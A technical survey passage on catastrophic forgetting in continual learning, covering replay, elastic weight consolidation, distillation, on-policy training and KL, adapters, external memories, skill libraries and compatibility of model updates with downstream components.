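A robot can also use a world model to generate experience of old tasks. Nijjer's dream rehearsal did this while the world model was still learning. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) freeze both the world model and the robot's main policy. The policy turns random noise into movements, and a small steering module learns which noise to feed it for each task. Forgetting can occur only in the steering module because it is the only part that trains.

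To protect an earlier task, the method starts from a stored first frame of one of that task's demonstrations. The world model predicts how the task would unfold from there under the old steering behavior. A penalty then keeps the noise the new module selects in those predicted states close to what the old module would select.

Tharwat and colleagues trained the module on eight unfamiliar LIBERO tasks in turn. The unsteered policy succeeded at 10.4% of attempts. The versions below differ only in the states on which they apply the penalty:

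| States used for rehearsal | Final success | Points lost after learning | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 78.3 | 0 |
| First frames only | 36.4% | 52.5 | about 400 |
| Stored real episodes | 73.9% | 11.6 | about 59,000 |
| Episodes imagined from first frames | 74.9% | 8.3 | about 400 |

Imagined episodes worked as well as real ones for rehearsal, although the world model simulated these tasks poorly. Policies trained to copy real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, while those trained on the world model's version of the same demonstrations succeeded 19.6% of the time. A world model that is too inaccurate for a policy to learn a task from can still help the policy retain it, because rehearsal only requires states that resemble those the robot will meet. On a real robot arm that learned three tasks in turn, success ended 30 points above the original policy with rehearsal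 and 15 points above it without, in 20 attempts per task.

The saving in storage is worth little. At the 64 × 64 resolution that the steering module takes as input, 59,000 colour images take up about 0.7 gigabytes, which would cost two cents a month at the prices Cho and colleagues quote. The comparison also leaves out the space needed for the world model. The method is more useful when nobody kept the old episodes, but it still performs worse than separate steering modules for each task, which reached 91.3%.

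### The limit for downstream components

Most of these studies measure whether the trained system can still do its old tasks. Replay includes old examples in training, but by the rotation argument, an encoder's representations can change enough to break a frozen component without raising the loss on those examples. Nijjer's agents showed such drift even with a buffer that kept every episode.

Liu and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch inside Pi0 by swapping parts between versions of the model from before and after it learned a new task. In all four suites, the new vision and language layers combined with the old action layers did worse on the old task than the reverse combination. They attribute this to new representations that no longer match those the old action layers were trained on. The model may also have lost some information, since the buffer held only ten moments per task.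 But when they retrained Pi0 on an old task, it regained its best performance in 6–11% of the original training time, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived. They did not repeat the swap with a larger buffer, so it is unknown how much mismatch remains when replay works well.

In GR00T, by contrast, the vision and language layers stayed frozen and only the action layers trained. The representations the action layers received therefore did not drift, so the 75-point drop without replay must have come from forgetting in the action layers.

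Replay protects a downstream component that uses the outputs that the replay loss constrains. Marek and colleagues' penalty keeps a language model's word probabilities close to their old values on the replayed text, which should help an application that uses the model's answers. The penalty doesn't directly constrain the model's activations, so a safety monitor that reads them could still break.

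## Regularisation and the choice of training signal

Regularisation penalises changes from a record of the old model's weights or outputs. Unlike replay, it needs no examples of the old tasks during new training. More recent work on language models instead compares kinds of training, because some change a model much less than others for the same gain on the new task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

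After a network has been trained on an old task and the data discarded, the old loss can no longer be computed at new weights. Close to the trained weights w*, however, its increase can be estimated as ½ (w − w*) · H(w − w*), where H is the Hessian of the old loss at w*. Adding this estimate to the new task's loss approximates training on both tasks at once.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore keep one entry per weight and estimate it from the Fisher information:

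F_i = average of (slope of log p(y | x) along weight i)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for input x. F_i is large if a small change in weight i would change the network's answers a lot. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) then minimises

new loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

where λ sets the importance of the old task. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

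For example, suppose the old loss has its minimum at (0, 0), with a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. The new task's loss is ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is smallest when the two weights add up to 2.

| Penalty on each weight | Final weights | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal (5 and 5) | (0.29, 0.29) | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| EWC (10 and 0.1) | (0.02, 1.80) | 0.16 | 0.02 |

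With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the model learns the new task almost entirely by changing the weight that the old task hardly uses. An equal penalty on every weight also protects the old task, but it keeps the model from learning the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels in a different order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. A penalty applied equally to all weights left it too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC let it learn the second and retain the first. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with scores capped at human level, for a maximum total of 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1. With it, the agents learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. The penalty was not the agents' only protection against forgetting, because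 they also had a short-term replay buffer and a few dedicated weights for each game.

### Where the approximation fails

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps one importance value per weight, so it ignores how weights work together. If the old task depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does no harm, but EWC penalises the change. Raising both by 1 does twice the damage that EWC estimates.

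Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates of weight importance by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values are informative about importance. But noise restricted to directions that have no effect according to the Fisher information did as much harm as noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights, when it should have done none. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

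Another fault is that many implementations compute F using only the correct answer, although the definition averages over all the answers the network might give. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that this shortcut weights each old example by the square of its error. With two possible answers, an example on which the network is undecided gets (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 times the weight of one it gets right with 99% confidence. Under the full definition, the ratio is only about 25. The shortcut therefore gives almost no protection to well-learned examples, which later training can still make the network forget. Dividing out the size of the error raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07).

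van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing F on five small image tasks, with 30 runs of each. The full definition gave 84.9% accuracy, and the cruder version in two popular software libraries gave 83.4%. That gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent. The gain over no penalty, which gave 69.5%, is far larger than any difference between the versions. On a simpler benchmark, the best λ differed between versions by orders of magnitude, so a λ copied from another paper may make EWC look much worse than it is.

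With more than two tasks, EWC as originally described also overcounts the early ones. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the weights after the second task already reflect the penalty for leaving the first task's weights, so separate penalties centred on each task's weights count the first task twice. A third task instead needs a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of both earlier tasks added together. The storage for this penalty does not grow with the number of tasks.

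### Learning without Forgetting

A penalty can act on a network's outputs instead of its weights. Distillation trains one network to match the output probabilities of another, instead of training it on correct labels. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use the old version of a network as the teacher for the new one. Suppose a network that recognises types of scene must learn to recognise species of bird:

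1. The old network processes each bird photograph, and the method records the probabilities it gives to the types of scene.
2. The network gets a new set of outputs for birds, and these train alone at first.
3. The whole network then trains to name the birds correctly while keeping its scene probabilities for the same photographs close to the recorded ones.

The comparison uses softened probabilities, which are the square roots of the originals, rescaled to add up to 1. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives more weight to the less likely answers, which carry information about what the old network treats as similar.

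The method needs no old images, but it checks the old outputs only on new images, which matters when the two kinds of image differ. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on the old task. Joint training mixes in the old images, so it amounts to replay with an unlimited buffer.

| Network, old task → new task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
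| AlexNet, objects → similar objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet, scenes → birds | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| AlexNet, objects → handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| VGG, objects → birds | 18.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

Distillation roughly halved the loss in three of the four cases. It did much worse than joint training when the new images gave little information about the old task, such as when the new images were digits and the old task used photographs. Li and Hoiem also tried penalising all the weights equally, which did worse than distillation. They suggest that many small changes in weights can add up to a big change in outputs. They did not test EWC.

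### Penalties and replay in language models

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on English and code. An equal penalty on all weights removed 29% of the forgetting but reduced what the model learned by 4%. A stronger penalty removed 64% of the forgetting and reduced learning by 15%. In the same setting, replaying old text as 1% of the training data removed 28% of the forgetting.

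They left out EWC because computing F requires the old data, though text generated by the model might serve as a substitute.

A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities failed in the opposite way. Even the weakest version that Han and colleagues tried removed 96.5% of the forgetting, but also 95.3% of the learning. Marek and colleagues had successfully used a similar penalty on text that the old model had generated. Han and colleagues had no old text, so they probably applied the penalty to the Korean text, where the model needed to change. The effect of a penalty on outputs therefore depends heavily on which inputs it covers.

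### On-policy training and the KL account

Developers usually adapt a language model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and raises the probability of those that score well. Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, which means the training data comes from the current model.

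In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can in simulation. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best results on old tasks at each level of success on the new one. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses on old tasks.

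Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = sum over answers a of old(a) × ln[old(a) / new(a)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the old model gives each a probability of 0.5. A new model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 is no more accurate, but its KL divergence from the old model is 0.51. Many models can solve a new task equally well but be at very different distances from the old model. On-policy training reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a nearby solution, whereas training on fixed examples can pull the model towards a distant one.

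To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network to name items of clothing and label digits. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve using only the KL from the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. In their language models, the figure was 71%.

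Two further tests provide the best evidence that the data matters more than the algorithm. In the first, supervised training on the correct digit labels calculated to be closest to the old network's own answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.

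### The dispute over KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on other tasks, including mathematics and safety.

They also attribute the result to on-policy data, and show that the data has to be updated as the model changes. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model wrote still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training data reduced forgetting substantially, and takes less computation than generating them at every step.

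According to Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Shenfeld and colleagues found KL to be a strong and consistent predictor of forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found its value "limited and inconsistent".

Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty on KL from the original model. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on following instructions. This result is compatible with the KL account, because Shenfeld and colleagues also used no penalty and claim that on-policy training keeps KL low without one. A decisive test would compare large models that have the same KL on the new task but reached it through different training. So far, the experiment with digits and clothing manipulates KL most directly.

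Chen and colleagues also show that the outcome depends on what the model is like before training. They simulated an old skill and a new one as two bell curves. A model that could represent only one curve forgot slightly more with the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning (an overlap loss of 0.70) than with the supervised objective (0.64). A model with a separate curve for each skill kept the old skill largely intact with the reinforcement learning objective, but had an overlap loss of 0.12 with the supervised one.

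Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Self-distillation, in which the teacher is a version of the same model, is a possible substitute. For instance, the teacher might have a worked example in its prompt, while the student answers without one and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's answers. The data is on-policy, and the teacher's answers stay close to what the model would already say. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation as a way for models to keep learning. On the KL account, it should cause less forgetting than training on answers written by someone else.

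### The output embeddings of rare tokens

Forgetting can also occur mainly in one part of a model. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, h, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of h with that token's own vector, called its output embedding. Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards h and pushes every other token's embedding away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

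An English word that never appears in Korean training text only ever gets pushed away. Each push is tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales it. For a gradient g that keeps the same sign and size, the step is roughly

learning rate × g / (|g| + ε)

With a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves at 83% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces this to 0.05%.

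Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time during training on Korean to find the source of the forgetting. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five models and did not reduce learning. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings removed almost none. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights, generally without reducing learning. In an eighth model, training collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, even with the higher ε.

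The result applies mainly when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary. When the models were trained on English instructions, the same change removed only 6–15% of the forgetting. In that case, most of the damage was in the body of the network, where the new learning also takes place, and freezing parts of the body often made the models learn less.

The learning rate matters at least as much as ε. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ cut forgetting by 78%, from 0.629 to 0.137, while raising ε at the higher rate cut it by 68%. The two can be combined, since raising ε at the lower rate removed 69.5% of the remaining forgetting.

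These experiments also give a reason to doubt that KL on the new task fully determines forgetting. Raising ε greatly reduced forgetting while the models learned Korean about equally well. The English tokens already had very low probabilities in Korean text, so lowering them further would barely change the KL measured on that text.

### Spurious forgetting

In spurious forgetting, a model stops giving correct answers that it still has the knowledge to give. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) attribute the term to earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples reversed the loss. They show that the loss can even reverse on its own. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, then only on facts about new people.

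When the new facts overlapped with those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. When the new facts overlapped only with group B's, recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and later declined permanently. The model never trained on group A again, so it must have retained the knowledge through the collapse.

A simplified model explains the pattern. The internal vectors for different facts share a common component, so training on one fact moves them all. If the new answers all come from the same part of the vocabulary, training moves the vectors in the same direction, which raises the scores of those answers for every question. Suppose a question about group A gives a score of 5 to the right answer, 3 to other answers typical of group A, and 1 to answers typical of group B. If the shift adds 6 to the group B answers, one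 of them wins with 7. The right answer still scores higher than the other group A answers, so subtracting the shift makes it the highest-scoring answer again.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that fixes the length of each internal vector. As the common shift grows, it leaves less of the vector to distinguish one fact from another. Learning the new facts also requires those distinctions, so further training shrinks the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the permanent loss.

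Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. Removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Engineers might therefore be able to repair some forgetting with little computation, and would do better to try early, before permanent forgetting builds up.

But damage along a common direction is sometimes harder to undo. The rare-token embeddings in Han and colleagues' models had also drifted together, and removing that shared drift after training undid less than 5% of the forgetting, because the rest of the drift had come to compensate for it. Preventing the drift during training worked far better.

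### Limits on change for downstream components

Like replay, a penalty limits breakage only if it covers the outputs that the downstream component reads. If the penalty keeps a module's vector within a distance d of its old value, the score of a frozen linear monitor with weights v can change by at most ‖v‖ × d. With ‖v‖ = 2 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.2, so a decision cannot flip if its original score was more than 0.2 from the threshold. By the rotation argument, EWC sets no such limit, because it calculates each weight's importance from the module's own answers.

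Limiting the KL protects an application that reads a model's answers because, by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of answer can change by at most √(KL/2). If the KL over whole answers is 0.02, the chance of an answer in a format that the application cannot read rises by at most 10 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the prompts used to measure the KL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured it on the new task, while an existing application mostly sends prompts of the old kind.

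Most of these experiments evaluate only the trained model, but Li and Hoiem's also measure breakage. In plain fine-tuning, Li and Hoiem froze the last layer for the old task while the layers beneath it changed, so the accuracy it lost was downstream breakage. They also tested Less Forgetting Learning, which freezes the same layer but penalises changes in the representation it receives. On six of seven pairs of tasks, this penalty reduced the lost accuracy by 31–73%. After training on birds, for example, the frozen scene classifier lost 3.1 points instead of 8.4. After training on handwritten digits, the penalty made almost no difference (10.2 points lost with it, 10.1 without), probably because it acted only on the new images.

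Wiest's derivation works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, and EWC is the case in which that quantity is the old loss. An engineer could make the penalty more targeted by using a downstream monitor's score instead, which would penalise changes most heavily in the weights that affect that score. This would require access to the monitor during training, so it could not protect undeclared consumers.

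## Frozen, modular and append-only designs

Append-only designs add new parts and leave old weights unchanged, whereas a penalty only discourages changes to those weights. The new parts can be whole networks, small adapters, or records that a model looks up while its own weights stay frozen.

### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each task its own network, called a column. When the first column has learned its task, they freeze it and start a second one with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below in both columns. In general, layer i of column k computes

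h_i^(k) = f(W h_{i−1}^(k) + sum over earlier columns j of U_j h_{i−1}^(j))

where h is a layer's output, W holds the column's own weights, U_j holds the connections from column j, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Information flows only from old columns to new ones, so an old column computes the same function whatever the later ones learn.

Progressive networks become large as tasks are added. If all columns are equally wide, column k needs k weight matrices per layer, one of its own and one for each earlier column. Ten tasks therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 matrices per layer, compared with one for a single task. *Continual Learning* (2020) adds that the system has to run every earlier column at test time. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used only a fraction of their capacity, so smaller columns or pruning might slow the growth.

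Old columns can speed up new learning. Rusu and colleagues scored learning speed as a percentage of that of a network trained from scratch. On Atari games, the median was 112% with two columns and 110% with ordinary fine-tuning. On 3D mazes, the means were 491% and 235% respectively, but the medians were only 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of the difference in means. Freezing a network and retraining only its output layer gave a median of 21% on Atari, so frozen features were a poor basis for learning a new game unless new capacity was added beside them.

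A progressive network cannot tell which task it faces, so someone must supply a task label to select the column.

### The exact guarantee

A system with several frozen parts can be written as

output = p_k(e(x)), with k = r(x)

where e is the encoder that prepares the input x, r is the router that picks a part, and p_k is that part. Freezing p_k guarantees only that it gives the same output for the same input. The system's answer to x stays the same if e(x) and r(x) also stay the same and no newer part adds anything to the output. In the steering example, the frozen policy failed because the encoder's outputs had changed places. Nijjer's stored actors likewise needed a code close enough to the old one and a router that chose the right actor.

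If all these conditions hold, the design prevents both forgetting and downstream breakage. A monitor that reads an old column gets the same numbers as before, which neither replay nor a penalty can guarantee.

### One adapter per task

Adapters are much smaller than columns. Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, train one LoRA adapter per task on a frozen image model, then freeze the adapter. Each takes up 1.18 megabytes, so 20 tasks need about 24. Their system, ContLoRA, chooses adapters without a task label:

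1. The frozen model, with no adapter switched on, turns the image into a list of 768 numbers.
2. The router compares this list with the stored average for every class seen in training. It treats each task as a set of bell curves centred on its classes' averages, and calculates how likely the image is under each task.
3. The system switches on the three most likely adapters, normally at a third of full strength each, and processes the image again.

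ContLoRA reached 88.6% accuracy on 100 kinds of object, learned five at a time.

Adding a new task can change which adapter the router picks for an old image, even though every old adapter is frozen. Suppose the router uses a single number, and the old task's images are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If a new task's images are spread around 3 with the same standard deviation, the router sends every image above 1.5 to the new adapter, including about 7% of the old task's images. Heidari and colleagues prove that the chance of picking the wrong task for an image is at most the sum of the overlaps between the curve fitted to its own task and the curves fitted to the others, plus an error term for how badly the curves fit the data. The overlap in this example is 13%, and each further task adds another term to the sum.

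Choosing the right adapter is not always enough, because two others are active with it. In Heidari and colleagues' tests, including the right adapter more often did not necessarily improve accuracy. Mixing adapters also creates a mismatch in the final classifier. The system recomputes the classifier after each task to cover new classes, using stored statistics of images processed by one adapter at full strength, but in use the classifier receives the output of a mixture.

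Other routers are similar. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) blends adapters according to each task's probability, and *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) stores two average vectors per task, one for images and one for text. Both compare inputs in a frozen representation, so the stored descriptions stay valid.

A router that keeps training can drift. In one test, *SAME* (2026) froze the first task's representations and all the parts that processed them, and let only the router change. Accuracy on that task fell by up to 2.1%, a small loss that can only have come from changes in the router's selections. *PASs-MoE* (2026) also found larger routing changes alongside lower accuracy on old tasks, but its router and adapters drifted together.

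### Forgetting with an adapter switched on

Switching off an adapter restores the original model exactly, so forgetting can occur only while the adapter is on. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The table gives average scores on tests of earlier abilities; a higher score means less forgetting.

| New training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
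|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instructions | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 0.559 | 0.567 |

The benefit was clear for code and almost absent for mathematics. Forgetting increased with the adapter's rank, which limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change a weight matrix.

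*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so the difference was not simply due to adapters learning less. At high learning rates, however, the adapters forgot more. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) found that, in a simplified network, an adapter protected the old task only if the network's units had not yet specialised in it. Once they had, the adapter reused those units and the network forgot as much as with full fine-tuning.

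Some of the shortfall in learning may be avoidable. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that trained adapters use far fewer directions than their rank allows. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), adding a curvature-based regularisation penalty to an adapter preserved about 4 percentage points of earlier performance that a plain adapter lost.

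### Adding facts to the weights

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, merging each fact's adapter into the model before training on the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if the training for each fact had repeated a single statement, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples.

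In a separate test with one early fact and ten later ones, retention of the early fact depended on how the later facts were taught. Accuracy on the early fact was 8–9% when the later facts were taught with repeated statements and 44–48% when they were taught with varied examples. The training data for the early fact itself made no clear difference.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried an append-only version, which kept every adapter separate, frozen and active. It scored 44.4% on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts, compared with 45.6% for merged adapters. The comparison is not exact, because the separate adapters covered fewer of the model's weight matrices. Still, leaving the old weights unchanged gave no visible protection, since each new adapter changed the outputs of the same layers. A penalty that made the adapters act in directions closer to perpendicular raised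 the score only to 46.7%, which is within the variation between runs.

A fact could remain partly learned even when the model failed to answer questions about it. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement's log-probability still retained 69% of the increase that training had produced.

### A frozen model with an external memory

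The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the relevant fact in its prompt. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 91% of questions correctly this way. That figure is not directly comparable with the 46%, because they marked these answers more leniently. The model was also always given the right fact. An external memory avoids the problem of forgetting, but it has to retrieve the right fact for each question.

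Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, connect a frozen Llama 3 8B to a growing graph of events, with timestamped links for "before", "after" and "at about the same time". To answer a question, the system finds matching events, follows links from them at random, ranks the events it reaches and puts the best ones in the prompt. They report about 7% less forgetting than with fine-tuning, and 5% better accuracy on the order of events than with ordinary text retrieval. These gains are small given that the frozen model cannot forget, and any remaining forgetting must have come from the graph, the retrieval or the way they measured it. To keep the graph manageable, DYNA also deletes old and poorly connected events, so the system can lose an event even though the model's weights never change.

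### Archived policies and a drifting index

An external memory can store policies as well as text. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, built TELAPA, an agent that learns MiniGrid tasks in sequence. After each task, it makes 1,000 mutated policies, starting from the trained one, and archives about 256 that still succeed but behave differently from one another. A network called the embedder measures these differences in behavior by turning a record of each episode into eight numbers. On the next task, the agent picks candidates spread widely across the archive, gives each a short trial and continues training from the most promising one.

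The embedder itself trains further after each task. The archived policies stay unchanged, but the numbers filed with them no longer match the embedder's current output, and the archive becomes harder to search. TELAPA limits this drift in three ways:

- A penalty keeps the embedder's output on a set of reference episodes close to that of a frozen copy from before the update.
- Training mixes in stored episodes from earlier tasks.
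- After each update, the agent recomputes the eight numbers for every archived policy.

Recomputing normally uses each policy's stored episodes, so the archive has to keep those too.

Average success was 0.706 over five tasks visited twice, compared with 0.507 for a version whose embedder never changed. A fixed embedder cannot drift, so the comparison shows the value of a learning embedder whose drift is corrected, but not the harm that uncorrected drift would do. The gap nearly disappeared when Lillo and Cheney presented the tasks in two other orders (0.903 against 0.890, and 0.927 against 0.915).

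TELAPA's archive did not prevent forgetting. By the end, the agent's success on tasks it had learned was on average 63% lower than just after training, presumably because the test scored the policy in use and not the archived ones. The agent did reach a good standard sooner, after 3.4 million steps compared with 5.5 million for an agent that stored one policy per task, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. TELAPA also needed 86 million extra steps of interaction to fill and search its archive, and about 53 gigabytes of memory compared with 10 for ordinary fine-tuning.

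### Versioned skill records

A skill library is an external memory made of text, and careless edits can damage it. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds a test and a version number to each skill. Each skill's record contains its purpose, its procedure and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a program can check against what the agent did. The agent passes if it meets criteria worth at least 70% of the total weight and violates none of the compulsory ones.

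The system adds skills when tasks fail and revises them when a rubric disagrees with the real outcome. In one case, the agent passed the rubric after collecting one object when the task required two, so the system added a count of distinct objects. It accepts a revision only if the new rubric predicts success and failure on stored attempts at least as well as the old one on three measures. Accepted revisions replace the current skill, so the library is not strictly append-only, though it keeps a version history.

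With Skill-V, the agent succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.9% and 72.7% for SkillRL. Skill1, which has a library of 5,000 skills, scored 97.5% on ALFWorld and 82.9% on WebShop. Skill-V's ALFWorld library grew from 55 entries to 205, with only ten accepted revisions. The table shows Skill-V's results on ALFWorld with some of its parts removed.

| Version | Success |
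|---|---|
| Library never changes | 73.4% |
| Adds skills but never revises them | 68.8% |
| Revises skills without the check on stored attempts | 75.0% |
| Retrieves skills by similarity of meaning alone | 71.9% |
| Full version | 95.3% |

These gaps are larger than the library's own contribution. With the full version's final policy held fixed, success was 78.6% with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The version that never changed the initial library scored only 73.4%. About 16 of the 22 points between that version and the full one seem to come from a better-trained policy, and about 6 from better skills. Ma and colleagues report no range across training runs. The policy also trained with this library, so it may depend on the skills' exact wording, as Feng and colleagues' findings suggest.

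### Retrieval from larger libraries

Keeping a skill in the library doesn't help if the agent never opens it. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) kept the relevant skills for 82 tasks installed and added irrelevant ones. The agents could see every skill's name and description and decided during the task which to open. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills they opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

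Task success fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%, and stayed above the 29% the agents averaged without skills. Someone who measured only task success would have underestimated how badly retrieval failed.

The agents could still recognise most of the right skills. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to choose skills, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones from the same library. In a smaller test, hiding the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%, although the prompt stayed about the same length. The agents missed relevant skills because plausible descriptions of other skills distracted them during the task.

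Selecting a few skills before the task begins therefore helps. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, a method that combined search with selection by a language model kept task success at 50.4%. Selecting skills in advance can still leave out one the agent needs later. *SkillDAG* (2026) warns that search by similarity alone also misses skills that a task needs only because other skills depend on them.

Studies disagree about how large a skill library can get before performance drops. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 to 100 skills for the GPT models it tested. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) gives that study's figures as 92% correct choices with 64 skills and 64% with 256. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30. Most methods in *SkillOps* (2026) did about as well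 with 2,000 skills as with 200. The number of skills alone is probably a poor guide, since the harm also depends on how similar the skills look and on whether the agent has to choose while it works.

### The cost of keeping old parts

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* recommends merging near-duplicate skills, which makes selection easier but means editing old skills and giving up the guarantee. Some apparent duplicates are worth keeping. Lillo and Cheney compared the archived policy that was best at its original task with others nearly as good at it. In 35.5% of the task pairs they tested, one of the others did better on the new task.

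A frozen part also cannot improve. In a progressive network, old columns cannot use anything that new columns learn. In Lillo and Cheney's study, the agent that stored one policy per task forgot almost nothing, but its average success was only 0.525 because policies that had learned a task badly never improved. Skill-V can revise its skills but never deletes them, so a fundamentally flawed strategy stays in the library under tighter restrictions.

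Keeping old modules also ties a system to whatever those modules were built on. A LoRA adapter, for example, is a correction to one set of weights, so engineers who move to a better base model must retrain every adapter or keep the old model running for those they have not replaced. If a provider hosts the base model and retires it, the adapters stop working even though nobody has changed them.

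## Updates designed to stay compatible with existing components

Engineers cannot keep every old module running forever, but they can train a replacement so that a chosen downstream component keeps working unchanged. That component may be a person, a policy, a search index or a program that reads labels, and protecting one of these often does not protect the others.

### People who have learned when to trust a system

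Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, treat a person who takes a model's advice as a downstream component, whose decisions can get worse when the model is updated. In their example, a model predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and a doctor learns over a year to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now accepts some bad advice. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps.

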